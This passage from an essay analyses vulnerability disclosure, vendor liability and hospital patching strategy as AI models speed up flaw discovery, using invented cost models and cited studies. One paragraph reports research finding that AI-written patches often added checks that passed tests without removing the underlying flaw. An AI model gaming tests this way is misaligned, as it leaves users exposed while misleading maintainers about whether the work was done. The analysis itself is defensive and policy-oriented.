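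The study's result transfers poorly to liability, however, because a notification law requires a company to disclose a breach but not necessarily to pay for it. Identity theft could have fallen because companies protected data better, or because people who were notified cancelled their cards. If the second explanation is right, the study supports warning hospitals quickly so that they can protect themselves, but it has no bearing on how carefully vendors write code.

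Cars and medicines are the usual examples of products that became safer under legal pressure. In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders of car and drug companies lost more from recalls than the recalls directly cost, which would give those companies a strong reason to avoid defects. But three years later George Hoffer and colleagues re-examined the car recalls and found little sign of such losses. Software vendors also have less to lose from a recall, because they write one patch that customers install themselves, while a carmaker has to pay a mechanic to repair every car.

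Small aircraft provide a more careful test. A 1994 American law generally ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small planes that were at least 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes on either side of that age and reported in 2012 that accidents became less likely when liability ended. Owners and pilots seemed to take more care once they could no longer expect to sue.

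The manufacturer had built these planes long before, so this doesn't show that liability fails to improve the design of new ones. It does suggest that a liability rule should leave hospitals some reason to install patches, though the analogy is imperfect because a pilot who takes risks may die, while a hospital's patients bear much of the harm from a late patch.

### Why the older results may mislead now

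Arora and colleagues studied a period when a vendor that delayed a patch could reasonably hope nobody else would soon find the same flaw. AI models make that hope less reasonable, which changes the added effect of a deadline.

A small model shows how. Suppose a vendor that patches a flaw in *T* days spends *c*/*T* dollars, because hurrying is expensive. Each day of delay causes *a* dollars of expected harm, and the vendor bears a share *s* of it through lost customers and complaints. The vendor's total cost is

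*c*/*T* + *s* × *a* × *T*

which is lowest when *T* = √(*c*/(*s* × *a*)). If the vendor bore all the harm, it would choose √(*c*/*a*), which is also the best time for the vendor and its customers together. Let *c* be 900,000, so that a 30-day patch costs $30,000, and let the vendor bear 4 percent of the harm. All the figures are invented.

| | Other people rediscover flaws slowly | Other people rediscover flaws quickly |
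|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per day of delay | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Best time to patch | 30 days | 6 days |
| Time the vendor chooses without a deadline | 150 days | 30 days |
| What a 90-day deadline changes | The patch arrives 60 days sooner | Nothing |

When rediscovery is fast, the vendor patches sooner even without outside pressure, but still takes five times as long as it should. A 90-day deadline no longer affects it, but a 10-day deadline would. A researcher who found in 2027 that 90-day deadlines had no effect might therefore wrongly conclude that vendors ignore outside pressure. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* analyses a fuller model, in which vendors typically patch later than is best for society and a shorter period of secrecy can correct the delay.

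Both models assume that the vendor can meet a shorter deadline, but AI may also make that harder. Suppose GateVPN's vendor can fix 20 flaws a month and starts receiving 30 reports a month. The backlog grows by ten each month, so after six months it contains 60 flaws and a new report waits three months for its turn. From then on, the vendor misses every 90-day deadline unless it hires people, works faster or lets some reports jump the queue.

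Project Zero's 2026 list may contain an early example. Between 25 and 28 August, the team reported 22 flaws in Apple's code for handling images. By 3 November, Apple had fixed eight of them, and the other 14 were due within the next 22 days. Apple may have planned to fix them together in one release, so the backlog doesn't prove that it was short of engineers. But Project Zero made 107 reports in total in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39 in the last seven months of 2025, and it is one of many groups now using AI to search for flaws.

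A vendor with a backlog will probably fix flaws with deadlines first. Those flaws will be patched faster, and any study of deadlines will count that as a success. But the flaws that the hospital's contractor reported without a deadline, and those the vendor found itself, may wait longer as a result. Neither Arora and colleagues' study nor Project Zero's figures can show whether this happens, because both track the reported flaws and not the rest of the vendor's queue.

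### A study that counts the flaws in products

It is hard to study whether pressure makes vendors ship fewer flaws, because the number of published flaws is a poor measure of quality. A vendor that starts searching its code properly will publish more CVEs, as Palo Alto Networks did in May 2026, even if the code is improving. Inspectors of Huawei's equipment could judge quality more directly and saw no overall improvement in 2020, but they examined only one company.

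AI makes a better measure possible. Researchers could give the same model the same tools and budget to search the binaries of old and new versions of many products, and count the serious flaws it confirms. If they used a better model on the newer versions, it would find more flaws and make those versions look worse. They would also have to leave out flaws that were already public when the model was trained, because it might remember them.

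The CRA provides a suitable comparison because, from December 2027, it will require an outside assessment for firewalls but not necessarily for VPN products. The two kinds of product do similar work, and the rest of the CRA applies to both. Suppose the fixed search finds an average of ten serious flaws per product in both groups in 2027. In 2030, it finds an average of eight in new versions of the VPN products and six in new versions of the firewalls. The average fell by two for VPN products and by four for firewalls, so the best estimate is that outside assessment removed two flaws per firewall.

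If the change in the number of flaws varies between products with a standard deviation of six, a study like this would need about 140 products of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of two flaws. Searching two versions of all 280 products would cost about $220,000 at $390 per search, the average for a full search with Veritas. The real cost would be higher because commercial products are larger than the programs in the Veritas test, and the researchers would also need permission to decompile them. There may not even be 140 firewalls with separate code, and a smaller study could reliably detect only a bigger difference.

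Vendors could also spoil the comparison. A vendor whose gateway is both a firewall and a VPN may try to avoid an outside assessment by describing the gateway as mainly a VPN. The researchers should therefore sort products by how vendors described them before the EU adopted the CRA in 2024. Many companies also sell both kinds of product and reuse code between them, so when an assessor finds a flaw in the firewall, the vendor may fix it in the VPN too. That would be good for the hospital but would make the assessment look less effective than it was. The researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the comparison with only companies that sell one kind of product.

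## Does finding more flaws make buyers safer?

Finding and reporting a flaw in the hospital group's software may not make the group safer, though all six views assume it does. Once a vendor publishes a flaw and a patch, the group has one more update to install, and attackers have one more N-day to try on every customer that hasn't installed it. If no attacker would ever have found the flaw, publishing it only added to the group's risk.

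### Rescorla's calculation

Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* turns this doubt into a calculation. It considers a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers then target customers who are slow to install it. *N* is the damage from those attacks.

If the researcher stays silent, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, which has probability *r*. The attacker then exploits it in secret, at a cost of *S*, until somebody notices. The vendor publishes a patch, and the attacks on slow customers follow anyway. So reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

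*r* × (*S* + *N*) > *N*

Suppose secret attacks through a flaw in GateVPN would cost its customers $6 million. Attacks after the flaw is published would cost them $2 million if they patch slowly and $400,000 if they patch fast. These figures are invented.

| Chance that attackers rediscover the flaw | Slow patching: silence | Slow patching: report | Fast patching: silence | Fast patching: report |
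|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400,000 | $2 million | $320,000 | $400,000 |
| 20% | $1.6 million | $2 million | $1.28 million | $400,000 |
| 50% | $4 million | $2 million | $3.2 million | $400,000 |

When customers patch slowly, reporting a flaw makes them safer overall only if the chance that someone else will find it is above 25 percent. When they patch quickly, the threshold is about 6 percent. Both figures are for all customers combined. A hospital that patches within a day benefits from nearly every report, while a clinic that takes three months suffers much of the harm that reporting causes.

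Rescorla would have thought this example too favorable to reporting. He expected secret attacks to do less harm than public ones, because an attacker who uses a secret flaw heavily soon reveals it. If secret attacks cost only $200,000 and customers patch slowly, reporting pays only when the chance of rediscovery is above 91 percent. However, a VPN gateway is a way into a whole network, and the attackers in the Check Point case had 32 days before the patch.

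Delay also has some value, because even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually, most people would rather suffer the harm in a few years than now. Using a 3 percent yearly discount rate and his estimate of how long flaws stay hidden, Rescorla calculated that reporting a flaw is justified only if an attacker's discovery would be at least 12 percent more costly than a researcher's. With a 12 percent discount rate, the threshold rises to about 52 percent.

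He concluded that the security industry should put somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into dealing with known ones. But he was writing about routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and he thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. He also noted that closed-source vendors might avoid the public attacks by fixing flaws without announcing them. Unannounced fixes work less well now that AI models can detect a security fix in a binary.

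### Whether a program runs out of flaws

Fixing flaws could also help by leaving fewer for attackers to find, but only if the fixes noticeably reduce the total. The share of flaws that people find also limits rediscovery. If people will eventually find 300 of a program's 1,000 flaws, in random order, the chance that somebody else would have found any particular one is at most 30 percent. If a program has so many flaws that years of searching barely reduce the number, rediscovery must be rare too.

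Rescorla looked for such a reduction in a US government database of vulnerabilities. In the most favourable reading of the data, half of a program's flaws were found in about two and a half years. But the data were also consistent with no shrinkage at all in the supply of undiscovered flaws.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), found a clearer trend in OpenBSD, whose developers take security unusually seriously. They examined 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and read old versions of the code to find when each had entered it. Of these, 87 were already in the May 1998 version with which the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

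The decline was slow. People needed at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. They had found an estimated 67.6 percent by the end of the period, according to a statistical model, so the chance of rediscovery over that time could have been as high as two thirds. In the GateVPN example, a chance that high would justify reporting even with slow patching.

The estimate is probably too optimistic. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so reports may have fallen partly because fewer people were looking. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 must have entered the code around 1999 and gone unnoticed through most of the study period and two more decades of inspection. This suggests that the estimate included only the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time.

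Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser (*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*). Both became more secure with time, although today's developers didn't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. A closed VPN may not have improved in the same way if its vendor has hardly searched the old code for flaws.

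### How often two people find the same flaw

Other researchers have counted rediscoveries directly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had kept many of them secret, and checked how often somebody else had made the same flaw public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and counted how often two separate parties had reported the same one.

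| Study | Flaws counted | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret exploits, after 90 days | 0.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret exploits, after a year | 5.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret exploits, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009 to 2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016 to 2017 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | All the software in the study | 12.7% |

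The length of the period explains much of the difference. When a researcher reports a Chrome flaw, a patch soon follows, and few people will look for the flaw after that. Herr and colleagues therefore could not count anyone who would have found it two years later. The exploits in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, which gave other people much more time to find the same flaws.

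Neither study measures exactly the rate in Rescorla's formula, which is how often attackers find a flaw that a researcher has kept quiet about. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it records when flaws became public, not when a rival spy agency found them in secret. If the hospital keeps its VPN for five years, the relevant rate is probably between RAND's one-year and 14-year rates. That range includes both break-even points in the GateVPN example, so the older evidence doesn't settle the question.

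Averages also hide people's tendency to search in the same places. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it independently within days of each other. Thor Lancelot Simon made this objection to Rescorla in 2004, writing that the bugs he found were often ones that others were likely to find. In a mailing-list thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

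### What AI does to rediscovery

Rescorla advised researchers to assume that they were the first to find a flaw unless they had evidence otherwise. The developers of the Linux kernel now assume that when AI finds a flaw, someone else has already found it. According to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), they handle these flaws in public, without an agreed period of secrecy, because AI tools keep finding the same bugs and secrecy only delays the fix. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule is part of the reporting guide for Linux 7.4.

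Other open-source developers describe the same change. In his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) says curl receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on its code. Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that secrecy matters much less now because attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws.

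An experiment by the security firm Echo seems to contradict them. Echo searched the same three open-source projects with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), a press release, filtering left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Echo concluded that a defender who relies on one model may miss what an attacker finds with another.

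But these results don't show that rediscovery is rare. The three models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it. In 43 of those finds, at least one other model found the same issue. So if one model found an issue, there was a 30 percent chance that at least one of the other two would also find it, more than twice the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues measured. The chance that a specific one of the other two would find it was about 16 percent.

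The real risk could be higher, because attackers can search repeatedly and can use the same model as the defender. It could also be lower for serious flaws, since many of Echo's 121 issues were minor. Echo sells a service that searches with several models, so it had a reason to stress the differences between them. Still, three inexpensive searches gave a figure of 30 percent, which is above the 25 percent at which reporting becomes worthwhile in the slow-patching example. The searches cost $22 for GLM-5.3, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Mythos.

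AI also makes it easier to attack customers after a patch comes out, which raises *N*. If attacks after publication cost $6 million instead of $2 million, the break-even point rises from 25 to 50 percent. AI therefore strengthens the case for finding flaws but weakens the case for publishing them to customers who can't patch. The Linux rule doesn't suit closed software, because outsiders who learn about a flaw in GateVPN can't write the patch themselves.

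### More patches than staff can handle

The number of patches has risen sharply. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that Microsoft's monthly releases covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. These totals depend on which flaws are counted. Only 208 of June's were Microsoft's own, and another count put July's total at 570. Across all vendors, the year's CVE count passed 100,000 on 13 November.

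People have to install each patch. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. A hospital group can't do that, and its suppliers may be short of staff too. Stenberg writes that each report to curl takes hours or days to assess, although the fix is usually quick. He also quotes the firm Contrast Security on an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on each would have cost about $128,000 before anyone fixed anything.

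When the flaws in PHP became public, some operators in Europe and elsewhere decided they couldn't patch in time and started taking websites offline on 21 October. The sites included some of the Dutch government's and the European Patent Office's, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026). Shutting systems down can do more harm than the nuisance of losing a public website for a day. For example, switching off a hospital's remote access can delay treatment.

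Patching in a hurry is also risky. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler write that the outages suggest the rush to patch is breaking systems. That is plausible, but large organisations also had outages before the rush, and several in one week could be a coincidence.

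AI-written patches may add to the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often because they fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Patches for six difficult flaws aren't typical of all patches, but the hospital has some reason to test even an urgent one.

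### How long the hospital can afford to test

Attackers have been getting faster for years. According to Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In the RAND study, the private group's researchers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit. According to EconoTimes, security executive Shane Fry says AI can cut weeks or months of such work to hours. That is one executive's estimate, but it is consistent with the OpenEMR attacks, which began within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVEs.

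Customers have not sped up their patching to keep pace. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the exploited flaws in their VPNs and other edge devices, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Those figures predate the 2026 surge in discovered flaws. Software makers can help by releasing updates more often, but customers still have to install them. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week release cycle (Slashdot, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026).

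A rough calculation, again with invented figures, shows how this changes the hospital's best choice. Suppose an untested GateVPN patch has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that costs $150,000, for an expected cost of $3,000. Ten days of testing would catch every bad patch, and two days would catch three quarters of them. Once an exploit exists, each day without the patch carries a 0.2 percent chance of a break-in that costs $500,000, for an expected cost of $1,000 a day.

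| Hospital's choice | Cost if attackers need 22 days | Cost if attackers need one day |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once, without testing | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Test for two days | $750 | $1,750 |
| Test for ten days | $0 | $9,000 |

Thorough testing, once the best choice, is now the worst. The hospital does best with a short test on a spare appliance, which it has to set up before the emergency.

### Why more flaws may not mean more break-ins

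Most flaws never lead to an attack. Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, titled his October review of the third quarter *Discovery ≠ Exploitation*. Hendrix and Faler note that later that month, the risk-monitoring company Dataminr questioned whether the wave of break-ins some had predicted was arriving. Ramy Rahman of the security firm ArmorCode told Reuters that a rise in published flaws doesn't show that attackers are succeeding more often.

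The new flaws that AI finds may also be less useful to attackers. Stenberg says they can be strange and hard to exploit, and that recent findings in curl tend to be less serious than older ones. But curl is among the most thoroughly inspected programs in the world, so its easy flaws are probably gone, while GateVPN may still have many.

Justin Elze, writing for the security firm TrustedSec in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026), points out that most intruders get in through phishing, stolen passwords, exposed remote access and flaws that have been public for some time. They don't need a new zero-day while these methods still work. In his view, the flaws that matter are those an attacker can reach without too much effort or expense. A flaw in an internet-facing gateway easily qualifies, but many others help only an attacker who has already broken into a computer.

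This should change the order in which the hospital installs patches. Suppose 600 patches arrive in a month and its staff can install 60 a week. In random order, a patch for a dangerous flaw waits five weeks on average. If the staff can identify the 30 patches that fix internet-facing systems or flaws on CISA's list of those attackers are known to use, they can install them all in the first week. The other 570 still matter, because an intruder may later use one of the flaws they fix to move through the network.

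Elze, writing in April, also expected AI to make unpatched known flaws more dangerous. So his argument is a good reason not to panic about the number of CVEs, but it offers little reassurance to a hospital that patches slowly and has a VPN exposed to the internet.

### Whether the flood will end

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said in November that he saw signs the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that he also credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel. In one part of the kernel, developers received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. That would ease the shortage of people to write patches. But Linux is one project with many skilled contributors, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes its maintainers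 as overwhelmed.

One reason to expect the number of newly found flaws to peak is that old software contains a finite number of them, so a faster search should eventually find them all. Tony Anscombe makes this argument for WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, and adds that developers can use the same models to remove flaws before releasing new software. He concedes that this may be "misplaced optimism".

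Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws and its developers add 100 new ones each year. Without AI, people find and fix 10 percent of the existing flaws each year, so the total stays the same. With AI, they find and fix half of the existing flaws each year.

| Year with AI | Flaws at the start | Flaws found and fixed | New flaws | Flaws at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
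| 3 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The number of patches jumps from 100 a year to 500, then falls back towards 100. By then the product has about 200 flaws instead of 1,000, so customers are safer even though they install as many patches as before. The hospital's problem is the first few years, when it has many more patches to install. In this model, Rescorla could be right about the slow searches of 2004 and Anscombe about the fast ones of 2026.

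That period could last longer than the table suggests, because better methods keep revealing flaws that earlier ones missed. According to WeLiveSecurity, a team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. The team found about 600 after improving how the models worked through the code, and about 1,000 after also training them on the properties of known flaws. By then, it was finding flaws faster than it could write proper reports.

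Echo's results also suggest that many issues remain to be found. Each model found an average of 48 issues, and any two models had about eight in common. If the models search independently and every issue is equally easy to find, that overlap implies a total of roughly 300 issues in the three projects (48 × 48 ÷ 8 = 288). The three models together found 121, less than half of that. Some issues are surely harder to find than others, which would make the true total higher than this estimate.

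### What the hospital can do without a patch

The finite-stock argument doesn't apply to products that no longer receive patches, because attackers can keep finding flaws in them and nobody fixes any. Ablon and Bogart call such flaws "immortal". The hospital should therefore replace an unsupported VPN appliance even if it still works well. A new one that costs $60,000 and lasts five years pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $500,000 break-in by 2.4 percentage points.

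In February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires US federal civilian agencies to list their unsupported edge devices, such as VPN gateways and firewalls, and remove them over the following 12 to 18 months. The directive doesn't bind private hospitals, but the hospital group could copy it. The group should start with the devices that face the internet, because attackers who can build an exploit in a day could strike long before the 18 months are up.

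Until the hospital can patch or replace a device, it can make the flaw harder to reach. For a VPN gateway, that might mean switching off an outdated protocol or accepting connections only from certain addresses. The hospital can't isolate the gateway completely, since doctors have to reach it from home. But it can put patient records on a separate part of the network that requires its own login, so that an intruder who takes over the gateway can't go straight on to them. An infusion pump that can't take updates is easier to isolate, because it usually needs to connect to only one or two servers.

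If attackers are already using a flaw and no patch exists, the safest choice may be to switch the gateway off. The hospital can do that only if doctors have another way to connect, such as a small second gateway from a different vendor. The spare will have flaws too, but attackers are unlikely to be exploiting zero-days in both at once. It should stay disconnected until the hospital needs it, except for regular updates and tests.

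The payroll vendor may take its service offline at short notice, as the operators of PHP websites did in October. The hospital can prepare by keeping its own copy of each month's payroll and arranging with its bank to repeat the last payment if the service is down on payday.
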